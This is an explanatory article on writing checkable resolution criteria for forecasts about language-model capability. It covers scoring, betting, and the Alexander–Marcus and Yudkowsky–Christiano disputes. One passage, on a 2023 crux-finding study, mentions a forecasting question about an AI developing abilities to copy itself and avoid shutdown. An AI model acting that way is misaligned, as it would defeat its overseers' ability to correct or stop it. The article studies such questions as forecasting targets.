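# Falsifiable resolution criteria for forecasts of language-model capability

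## What makes a forecast about language models checkable

A resolution criterion is the written rule that decides whether a forecast came out right or wrong. Such rules matter most where people argue in loose terms, as they often do about what language models will be able to do. Some people expect larger models to keep gaining abilities, while others expect some ability, usually named as understanding or common sense, to remain beyond them. Both camps have made predictions, but many cannot be checked because nobody wrote down what would count as a miss.

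In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave a 97% chance that someone would produce a language model "significantly better than the current state of the art, by Gary Marcus' admission" before 2030. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is a prominent critic of these systems, so the forecast would come true only if an opponent agreed that they had significantly improved.

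### Language models and the scaling hypothesis

A language model is a program trained to predict text. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that govern its output) so that it gives more probability to the text that actually comes next in a huge quantity of writing. The trained model can answer questions, write and carry out tasks because a request is also text that the model can continue. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave their model an instruction, sometimes with a few worked examples, and the model did the task "simply by predicting what comes next".

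That model was GPT-3, OpenAI's third GPT model. The first, in 2018, had about 100 million parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right when given only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. It could also unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic, although nobody had trained it specifically for those tasks. Brown and colleagues found that it still struggled with some other tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another.

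In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many models of different sizes and recorded each one's loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model gives more probability to the true next word. The loss fell smoothly as model size, data and computation grew together. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by only about 5%, and the fitted curve implies that ten times the computation cuts it by about 11%. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten eventually, though they saw no sign of this in the range they tested. The slope also differs between training set-ups, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical pattern, not a theorem.

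The scaling hypothesis extends the scaling laws by claiming that more computation and data will keep bringing new abilities as well as lower prediction error. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay written in response to GPT-3, argued for a strong form of this claim, in which intelligence comes from simple units and learning rules applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. The essay also acknowledged that standard test scores would not have led anyone to expect GPT-3's most surprising behaviour, and that nobody knew how to predict which ability would appear at which level of prediction error. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from a smooth error curve alone whether next year's model will be able to draft a contract. Most disputes in this field concern this gap between predicting error and predicting abilities.

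OpenAI increased training computation roughly 100-fold with each whole-number generation before GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks, because OpenAI had focused on post-training, the further training that follows the main run of text prediction. "Scale" can therefore mean several things, so anyone forecasting its effects has to specify which one they mean.

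### Claims that an observation could contradict

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a claim belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. He called this property falsifiability. An unfalsifiable claim may still be true, but no evidence could show that it is wrong.

The claim "these models will never truly understand" cannot be checked because there is no agreed observation that would count as true understanding. A forecast that something will never happen can still be checkable. For example, a single model that adds three-digit numbers refutes "No language model will ever add three-digit numbers". But whenever a model passes a test of understanding, a defender of the first claim can reply that the test did not require understanding after all. One of the puzzles that Marcus put to GPT-2 described four plates with one cookie on each. GPT-2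 gave the total as 24, and a later version of GPT-3 gave it as 4, as Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. The later answer contradicts any claim that such models cannot count cookies, but, as Alexander said, it does not settle whether they understand.

Optimistic forecasts can be unfalsifiable too. "Some future model will reason as well as a person" gives no date, so no number of failures can refute it, because a later model might still succeed. Scott Alexander came close to this on Astral Codex Ten when he asked whether some later GPT, "not necessarily 4, but 5, or 10", might solve every reasoning problem. If the original forecast adds "by 31 December 2029" and everyone agrees how to test reasoning, it can be shown false on 1 January 2030.

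Someone reading about the cookies in January 2020 could have replaced both vague sentences with a forecast that, by the end of 2022, a language model open to the public would correctly answer at least 90 of 100 new counting puzzles, with one attempt at each. A believer and a doubter would then have to agree on whether a model had passed, even if they still disagreed about what a pass meant.

### From a claim to a question

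Forecasters call a claim in this form a forecasting question. It has a statement of what will happen, a date, a resolution criterion, and a resolver. The resolver is the person, panel or organisation that applies the criterion when the date comes. The cookie example more or less has the first three, but it leaves open who writes the puzzles and marks the answers, which could easily cause a dispute.

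Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, use the term "proto-question" for a question whose general meaning is clear but whose wording is too loose to settle objectively. Their system drafted thousands of these and then tightened them. One finished question asked whether at least eight F-16 Block 70 aircraft would physically arrive in Bulgaria by 23:59:59 UTC on 31 December 2025. The aircraft model, the number, the word "physically" and the time zone each rule out a possible dispute over the answer.

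Even carefully worded questions can fail. According to Bosse and colleagues, Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write and vet the questions, has annulled about 8% of them, for reasons ranging from ambiguous terms to data that was never published. Resolvers also make mistakes. An expert rechecked 100 questions that AI agents had resolved and found errors in four of the resolutions. Two gave the wrong answer, and two gave an answer when the question should have been void.

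Even a careful forecast can lack details needed to check it. In September 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, wrote that GPT-6 would "probably" be trained with more computation than GPT-4.5. A year later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and described it as the product of its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The forecast was right, but it had no date, so a long delay could not have made it wrong. It also named no resolver, and it could not be scored because it said "probably" instead of giving a numerical probability. Epoch AI pointed out that training computation is hard to define. For example, if a large model writes the training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's training should count towards the smaller one's total. Someone would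 have had to settle that question if the result had been closer.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of 97% is not refuted if the event fails to happen, since the forecaster allowed a 3% chance of exactly that. Forecasters therefore grade probabilities by degree. The most common grade is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Write the forecast as a probability p between 0 and 1, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference:

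Brier score = (p − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Alexander's 97% forecast would score (0.97 − 1)² = 0.0009 if it came true. In the same post, he gave 66% to a harder claim, that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems. That forecast would score (0.66 − 1)² = 0.1156 if it came true.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
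|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 66% | 0.1156 | 0.4356 |
| 97% | 0.0009 | 0.9409 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 66% chance. Reporting 66% gives an expected score of 0.66 × 0.1156 + 0.34 × 0.4356, or about 0.224. Reporting 97% to sound sure gives 0.66 × 0.0009 + 0.34 × 0.9409, or about 0.321, which is worse. For any belief, the expected score is lowest when the stated probability equals the believed one.

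A single score is weak evidence of skill, because a lucky guess at 97% earns the same 0.0009 as a well-founded one if the event happens. Bosse and colleagues stress that it takes many questions to distinguish a well-judged 70% from a badly judged 60%. On their set of 1,499 questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.134 and OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.149. About 29% of the events happened, so a forecaster who answered 29% every time would have averaged about 0.207. Public disputes about language models rarely produce more than a handful of dated forecasts per person, which is far too few for such a comparison.

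A forecaster can also get a low Brier score by answering easy questions. A 97% forecast for an event that nobody doubts scores 0.0009 when the event happens. To learn which side of a disagreement was right, one needs questions on which the two sides gave different probabilities.

### Odds and evidence

Bets reveal such differences. The break-even probability of a bet is the stake divided by the sum of the stake and the possible winnings. A person who risks $300 to win $100 therefore breaks even, over many such bets, if the event happens 300 / (300 + 100) = 75% of the time. Someone who takes this bet to make money in effect puts the chance above 75%, and whoever takes the other side puts it below. By the same formula, to win $1, a bettor would break even by risking about $32 at 97% and a little under $2 at 66%.

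Two people can both expect to gain from a bet whenever its break-even point falls between their probabilities. If a believer says 90% and a sceptic says 40%, both expect to gain at odds that break even at 65%. If both say 97%, no such odds exist. An accepted bet puts only a bound on each person's probability, and the bound is rough because people also bet for publicity or decline because they dislike gambling.

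The result of a bet determines who pays, but how far it should change anyone's mind about the larger dispute depends on the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the result if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds one gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards.

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the claim that scale alone will produce reliable practical reasoning, and a new, larger model then passes a test. If a pass had a 90% chance if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false (the test might reward memorised answers), the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and the estimate should rise to 60%. If a pass had only a 10% chance if the claim is false, the ratio is 9, and the same pass should raise the estimate to 90%. In the first case, a failure would have changed the estimate more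 than the pass did, because its ratio is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, lowering the estimate to 20%.

### Three questions about the disputes

A sceptic who thinks a model could pass a test without the disputed ability puts the likelihood ratio near 1, and so has no reason to stake a reputation on that test. The believer has to find a test that the sceptic thinks a model without the ability would fail.

Alexander's forecast resolves on whether Marcus admits an advance. Marcus's admission is evidence about the models only to the extent that he would be more likely to make it if the advance were real than if it were not. A critic might concede a small improvement out of politeness, or refuse to concede a large one.

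A question that asked only whether GPT-6 Astra was "clearly better" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would resolve yes on an OpenAI researcher's account and no on Artificial Analysis' general index. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, the researcher, Aidan Clark, told reporters that the tests the company tracks during training pointed to a bigger jump than the previous model had brought (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). On the same day, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 on the general index, the same score as Sol. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported a different index, which ranked Astra first overall, four points above Sol, but behind a rival at writing software.

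## Finding a claim on which the two sides disagree

Alexander's 97% forecast arose from a public argument with Marcus that lasted about a week in June 2022. Each man proposed claims for the other to bet on. They agreed about some of these, and the claims they clearly disagreed about were hard to settle.

### Alexander and Marcus, June 2022

The argument began when DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, muddled Alexander's requests for stained-glass designs. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of the problems. A reader called Vitor objected that the more basic fault was the lack of a world model (an internal picture of things and their causes that a system can reason from), and offered to bet. Alexander accepted and explained why on Astral Codex Ten. He had seen the same cycle several times. A company releases an impressive system, a critic (usually Marcus) shows that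 it fails at something trivial, and within a year or two a bigger system of the same kind succeeds, so the critics look for something slightly harder. The newest GPT-3 could handle most of the prompts that earlier models had failed. Alexander did not think this refuted Marcus, because the makers of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, could also have fixed any single complaint about it without making it intelligent.

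Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He granted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to get any given example right. But he saw no sign that the models had acquired world models. He thought more text had made them better at matching patterns, but that anyone who cared to could still break them. He then offered a bet, with terms to be negotiated. If OpenAI gave him and his collaborator Ernest Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and GPT-4 was basically the same architecture with more data, they would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. OpenAI had never given the pair access to GPT-3 when they asked in 2020, so they had tested about 150 examples through someone else's account.

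Alexander declined because he also expected them to find many problems, and nobody in the argument had said that GPT-4 would be free of errors. He doubted that the errors of current models showed what later models would get wrong. If GPT-2 could solve, say, 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 could solve 40%, he asked, why shouldn't some later model solve them all? He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Five-year-olds have the same brain parts as adults but use them less well, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean that a faculty is missing. One child is very weak evidence, but the argument only requires that this be possible. Alexander thought there was a roughly 50% chance that a large enough network would develop world models without anyone building them in.

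Marcus then listed five forecasts of his own. Three concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as intelligence about as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a human's, or more so. They also refer to deep learning and neurosymbolic systems. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers, and GPT-3 is one such network. Neurosymbolic systems combine these networks with explicit symbols and rules, an approach Marcus has long argued for.

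| Alexander's forecast | His probability | Marcus's response |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, someone produces a language model based on deep learning that is significantly better than the state of the art, by Marcus's admission | 97% | Basically agreed |
| Before 2030, such a model makes few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, for example by beating a ten-year-old | 66% | Found "deep learning based" too vague |
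| The first system that most people accept as AGI descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Found "descendant" too soft |
| That AGI also involves no paradigm shift centred on people deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems | 66% | Gave about 20% and accepted the bet |
| That AGI involves no further paradigm shift at all, beyond the minimum needed to handle more than short text | 40% | Gave about 10% and accepted the bet |

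In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus called his own GPT-4 offer a "sucker bet" and said that Alexander had been wise to refuse it. He was sure that language models could still improve a little, so he did not dispute the 97% forecast. He objected that the next two forecasts allowed too many outcomes. A system in which deep learning was one of a dozen components might still count as based on deep learning. If the first AGI were half language model and half CYC, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, both camps could claim that it descended from their approach.

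Marcus thought the whole discussion was about the paradigm shift. He gave a 90% chance that the field needed one and an 80% chance that it needed to bring in symbol manipulation. In *Open Thread 228*, Alexander (2022) listed these figures beside his own and then ended the exchange, partly because Marcus had complained of being singled out from the many people who shared his doubts. Alexander did not propose a stake or wording for either of the bets that Marcus had accepted.

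### What a bet requires

Suppose that a believer gives an event probability p and a sceptic gives it probability q. Together they put $1 into a pot, b from the believer and 1 − b from the sceptic, and whoever is right takes all of it. The believer expects to win 1 − b with probability p and to lose b with probability 1 − p:

p(1 − b) − (1 − p)b = p − b

By the same calculation, the sceptic expects to gain b − q. Both amounts are positive only if b lies between q and p, so the believer's probability must be higher than the sceptic's. The two expected gains add up to p − q, whatever stakes the pair choose.

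Alexander put the forecast about neurosymbolic systems at 66% and Marcus put it at 20%, a large enough gap for a bet. With a pot of $100, Alexander could put in $43 and Marcus $57, and each would expect to come out $23 ahead. Marcus gave no number for the forecast about his own admission. If he had said 95%, their combined expected gain from a $100 pot would have been $2, after a wait of up to seven and a half years. They disagreed even less on the GPT-4 offer, because Alexander had no reason to think failures less likely than Marcus did.

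The same gap limits what an onlooker can learn about which man's general view of scaling is right, assuming each man's probability follows from his view. If one view gives an event 97% and the other gives it 95%, its occurrence has a likelihood ratio of 0.97 / 0.95, or about 1.02, and would move an undecided onlooker's probability for the first view from 50% to 50.5%. If the event failed to happen, the ratio would be 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6 and that probability would fall to 37.5%, but both views make this outcome very unlikely. If both views gave exactly 97%, the ratio would be 1 either way and the onlooker would learn nothing. With 66% against 20%, the event's occurrence has a ratio of 3.3 and takes the onlooker to 77%, while its non-occurrence has a ratio of 0.425 and takes them to 30%.

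That calculation makes the neurosymbolic forecast look better than it should, because the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Marcus gave 80% to the field needing symbols, but a successful system might include symbols it did not need. Alexander gave 66% to AGI both descending from deep learning and avoiding a neurosymbolic shift. Since he gave 90% to the descent alone, his probability for the shift must lie between 24% and 34%. That is still far from Marcus's figure, but a bet would have required a single claim to which both men had assigned a probability.

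It would also have needed a date and a way to recognise a paradigm shift. Marcus tried to define a shift as anything outside the current way of building models, using a short description of it that he borrowed from Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, a researcher at Edinburgh. His example was a system that uses a language model as one component alongside a memory for symbolic propositions. A reader asked whether a published model with an external memory already qualified. Alexander described a similar problem in *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022). Metaculus had a question on whether experts would attribute all or most of the first AGI to deep learning, and Alexander could not get a clear estimate from Marcus, who doubted that anyone could quantify "most".

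### Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

Shortly before Marcus's argument with Alexander, Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus responded in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* by offering to bet him $100,000 against it. Marcus listed five things that he predicted AI would be unable to do in 2029, ranging from following the plot of a film to turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them. In June 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system had to do all three.

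The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other experts soon brought the pool to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that Kevin Kelly, co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, had offered to host the bet and that Musk had said nothing.

In an article for Duke CE, an executive-education company, Wadhwa described the offer as even money, so anyone who thought AGI more likely than not by 2029, and who accepted the five tasks as a fair test of it, should have expected to profit. Metaculus forecasters leaned towards Musk's side at the time, and Alexander remarked that somebody else with a spare $500,000 could probably make money by taking the bet. A bet therefore requires the two sides to hold different probabilities, but that difference does not guarantee one. Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should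 either accept or admit that his pronouncements were off-the-cuff hunches. His silence is weak evidence that they were, since a very rich person can ignore a profitable bet for many reasons, and Wadhwa and Marcus acknowledged that the sum was trivial to him.

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not happen by the end of 2025. Marcus then announced in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh had raised the offer to $10 million. Musk did not answer either offer, and his staff did not reply when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about the bet.

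This time Marcus thought that Musk was right to decline the bet. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus took the prediction to mean that AI would do any intellectual work that any human can do. On that reading, he and Hankejh would have won by producing one piece of work that the best humans could do and AI could not, and he thought there might be millions. He expected to win this bet as surely as the one about GPT-4. But Musk had made a sweeping claim in public, whereas Alexander had never said that GPT-4 would be free of failures, so Musk's refusal counts a little more against his stated confidence.

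Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote that the 2024 prediction had not come true. Musk had just newly predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered another million dollars, and Musk did not respond to that offer either.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, spent several days looking for something to bet on. Yudkowsky thinks AI far beyond human ability could arrive abruptly, with little earlier sign in economic figures. Christiano expects a fast but fairly continuous rise, in which AI transforms the economy before it far exceeds human ability.

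In their published discussion with Ajeya Cotra, Christiano and Yudkowsky repeatedly struggled to find a claim to bet on because each thought his own view fitted the present world perfectly well. Yudkowsky predicted that if he pointed to a trend, Christiano would offer to bet that it would continue, and Yudkowsky would object that the trend belonged to his own view, not Christiano's. Cotra, a researcher who was trying to broker a bet, suggested choosing a basket of performance measures and betting on how many would break upward within two or three years. Yudkowsky worried about how Christiano would define a break. He also expected any trend that people can benchmark to continue, at least for the next step, partly because developers aim at the benchmarks. He thought people's sense of how intelligent a system is would be harder to fool, but also much harder to measure and bet on.

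Christiano found this frustrating. Yudkowsky had repeatedly said that reality surprised people who reasoned as Christiano did, and Christiano replied that anyone who believes this ought to be able to name some future case in which the reasoning would fail. The demand is fair, but a view can be wrong about the distant future and still agree with its rival about the next three years. Yudkowsky preferred to start from the final period before superhuman AI, which the two men did picture differently, and work backwards. He named some events that would fit Christiano's view better than his own, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, or ordinary, fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year. But Christiano's view did not commit him to either event by any particular date, so only Christiano could win on them, as Yudkowsky pointed out.

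Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before the world economy was growing at a sustained 7% a year, and he guessed that Yudkowsky might say more than 90%. On those figures, a proof that came first would have favoured Yudkowsky's view by a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. But Yudkowsky would not commit to 90%. He was confident mainly that such growth would not come before the end of the world, and he put the chance of a proof before then at about 40% if the world ended within five years and 65% if it ended later. Christiano then added that a proof would not surprise him much. The question could not settle much between them, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability that the proof would come before the growth.

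Small disagreements can add up, so Christiano suggested pooling several. Suppose he gave 5% to each of five startling events, Yudkowsky gave 20% to each, and none of them happened. If the events were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be (0.95 / 0.80)⁵, or about 2.4 in Christiano's favour. They never assembled such a set. They did give different probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, warned that this bore little on their deeper dispute. He thought many other questions did bear on it, but they had not found a disagreement on any of those.

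### The search for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute searched more systematically in April and May 2023, when Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100, so the 11 sceptics doubted the danger but not necessarily AI's future capabilities. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at general forecasting, and two were experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

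Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned, and many participants did not attribute these changes to the project's arguments. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

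The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would usually be known by 2030 and would shift their forecasts as much as possible. Suppose that someone puts the risk at 20%. She gives a 20% chance that a certain warning sign will appear by 2030, and would raise her forecast to 30% if it did and lower it to 17.5% if it did not. Weighted by their probabilities, the two forecasts average 20%, as they must if she is consistent, but she expects her forecast to change by 4 percentage points on average. If her forecast would stay at 20% either way, the question is not a crux for her.

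One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would report that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said that a real demonstration would shift their views, which theoretical arguments had not done, and the concerned group said that years without one would reassure them. But the researchers calculated that the answer would reduce the disagreement by only about 5%, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair of participants.

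Neither progress in many AI capabilities, a constant topic in this debate, nor AI's near-term economic effects were strong cruxes. The participants' other answers help explain why. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among concerned participants.

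Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a large disagreement may never have one decisive question, because people who knew of such a question would already disagree less. That seems right if both sides expect the same answer, but two groups could stay far apart because they expect opposite answers, and a question of that kind would be very useful. Better search methods may help. In *Conditional Trees*, a companion study from the Forecasting Research Institute, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to draw out informative questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how far each answer would move their estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. On average, the interview questions that resolved in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

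Opponents in other fields also tend to keep their theories after working together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. In the AI study, one question that proved highly informative to both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds about the risk over time.

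## The parts of a resolution criterion

Marcus accepted two of Alexander's forecasts as bets, but neither man wrote down the terms. They would have had to specify which systems count, what the task is and what level of performance counts as success. They would also have had to agree on the number of attempts, the help and tools allowed, the date, the evidence, who would judge the result and what would happen if nobody ran the test. People usually don't notice a missing term until the result is close or someone has bet money on it.

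### Which systems count

A forecast about "a language model" may come true inside a company before anyone outside can check it. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran a pilot round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on research-level problems. According to Scientific American, AI companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models. Someone who had predicted that "AI" would do well and someone who had doubted it could both have claimed to be right, depending on which results they cited.

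A resolution criterion can count systems that a developer uses only internally, or it can require public availability. Either choice is reasonable if the forecaster makes it in advance. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gives probabilities for several dozen events and uses both approaches. Its forecast of an AI that can join a company like a remote employee by the end of 2027 allows for a system used only internally, but its forecast that AI will outperform most research mathematicians by the end of 2028 allows only publicly available tools.

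When people disagree about a method, this clause also has to describe how the system works. Marcus made his 2022 offer assuming that GPT-4 would be "basically the same architecture but with more data". That was fair, because he doubted one method rather than every possible machine. In the same post, he claimed that language models are inherently weak at understanding the world, but exempted those "hybridized with symbolic systems".

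But OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's design when it released the model in March 2023, and Marcus complained that "we don't know what the architecture is". Nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4 met his condition. If Alexander had taken the bet and GPT-4 had made no mistakes, Marcus could have replied that OpenAI must have changed the architecture, and Alexander could not have shown otherwise. A condition like this needs a default outcome for when the developer keeps the design secret.

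### Language models that work with a proof checker

A similar problem came up in October 2026, when people disagreed about whether a language model's success using Lean supports Marcus's case for hybrid systems. Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs that a person or a model has written in its formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Lean does not learn those rules from data, so it is a symbolic system in Marcus's sense.

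On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of papers by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems in mathematics. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The next day Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objected that OpenAI had explained neither the architecture nor the procedure. He asked whether the model had written its proofs in one go for Lean to check afterwards, or whether there had been some back-and-forth. He thought the system might be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean that would not work outside mathematics.

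How Lean is used affects how much credit the language model gets. If Lean only checks finished proofs, the model found them without it. If the model sends drafts to Lean, reads the error messages and tries again, Lean is part of what solves the problem. Developers can also use Lean during training by rewarding the model for each proof that Lean accepts. A model trained this way might later work without Lean, but some of its skill would have come from training with a symbolic system.

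Marcus had long favoured the hybrid reading. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) drew on two Google DeepMind systems that combine neural networks with symbolic software. In May 2026, he called the AI labs' adoption of neurosymbolic tools "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years (Marcus, 2026). That November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stressed how heavily the two had relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics.

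Other researchers give symbols a smaller role. Scientific American reported that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element "probably a mistake". Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, expects symbolic systems to remain useful as tools but not to form the core of an intelligent system. The Decoder's *AI math olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols* discusses his view alongside the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where models from Google and OpenAI reached human-level performance working entirely in natural language.

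Marcus is right that symbolic software contributed to the Riemann proof, and the olympiad results show that language models can do hard mathematics without using it. Both facts fit his position and Lampinen's, because "hybrid" can mean anything from a model that uses a calculator to one with symbols built into its reasoning. Unless he commits himself beforehand, Marcus can also credit Lean when a hybrid system succeeds and blame the language model when it fails elsewhere. A better test would give one model the same new problems with and without Lean. A large drop in its score without Lean would favour Marcus, and a small one Lampinen. Measuring Lean's contribution during training would require training a second model without it, which would cost far more.

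### The task and the pass mark

A question is ambiguous if its terms have several reasonable meanings. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts, includes Will Brown's prediction that within a year there would be "at least 5 serious players in the west releasing great open models". The forecast gives a number, but one person could count three such players and another eight from the same list of companies, depending on what they consider "serious" and "great".

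An underspecified question has clear terms but no rule for some of the possible outcomes. For example, a question might resolve yes if a journal article finds that speech-recognition software makes fewer errors than people do. The article might find that the software makes fewer errors on business meetings but more on most other recordings. The meaning of "error" is clear, but the question has no rule for a mixed result. Mixed results are common in AI, so the writer should specify whether a system has to do better in one area, on average or in every area.

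Ren and Khoja chose "everywhere" for their forecast about research mathematicians, so the answer is no if there is even one niche area where public AI tools cannot do the research. They gave a yes a 40% chance, compared with 85% for an AI that can write one number-theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, by the end of 2029.

The pass mark also has to cover partial success. OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of its 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate is about 9% if all 372 count and 6% if only full solutions do. In First Proof's second round, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best model got "six or seven" of the ten problems basically right, so a bet with a pass mark of seven would have depended on a marker's judgment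 of one proof.

For claims about reliability, it matters who is looking for the errors, because the same model could easily pass an everyday test and fail an adversarial one. Ren and Khoja gave an 85% chance that hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as facts, will be more or less fixed by the end of 2028. Their forecast can come true even if experts can still provoke hallucinations with specially crafted text, as long as most everyday users cannot. They were stricter about an AI that watches chess videos and detects when a player breaks the rule that a touched piece must move. Testers must first have had ample opportunity to look for videos that fool it, and it must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations. Marcus's GPT-4 offer was also adversarial, since he and Davis would have looked for failures.

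### Attempts, help and tools

Without a limit on attempts, a forecaster can count one success and ignore any number of failures. For example, the figure of 372 solved problems is much more informative alongside the number OpenAI's model tried, which was about 4,000. Marcus complained on 7 October that the failure rate was unknown, and Leech and colleagues reported the total three days later.

Testing more models raises the chance that at least one will pass by luck. If 20 models each have a 2% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A forecast that "some model" will pass therefore becomes more likely to come true as companies release more models, even if the new models are no better than earlier ones.

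Sceptics can also benefit from unlimited attempts. Marcus's offer on GPT-4 set no limit on how many questions he and Davis could ask, though he allowed that they might find fewer "absolute howlers per attempt" than they had with GPT-3. Measuring that improvement would have required a bet on the failure rate rather than on the number of failures they found.

The Riemann proof shows why a criterion needs a rule on human help. Marcus pointed out that Alpöge had guided Claude over months, and he doubted that current AI could have produced the proof alone. The proof clearly fulfilled the forecast "AI will help prove the Riemann hypothesis" but not "AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis without human guidance." People would have disagreed about whether it fulfilled "AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis."

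For their *Annals* forecast, Ren and Khoja rule out detailed guidance on the mathematics and limit computing costs to $100,000 per paper. The limit excludes a system that could write such a paper only at a higher cost. It now looks generous, since Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average cost per OpenAI result at $100 to $1,000.

### The date and the evidence

The writer has to choose which event the deadline applies to. A company might train a model in November, test it in December and release it in February. If the deadline is 31 December, the forecast could come true or fail depending on whether it refers to the test or the release. The deadline can also be vague. Ren and Khoja ask whether an AI will be able to write a high-quality film script "in early 2028", a period that could plausibly end in February or April.

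The evidence clause specifies what record will resolve the forecast. For the film script, Ren and Khoja accept a system that the public cannot use "as long as it's confirmed to exist", but they do not say who has to confirm it. Readers could therefore disagree about whether a company's announcement is enough.

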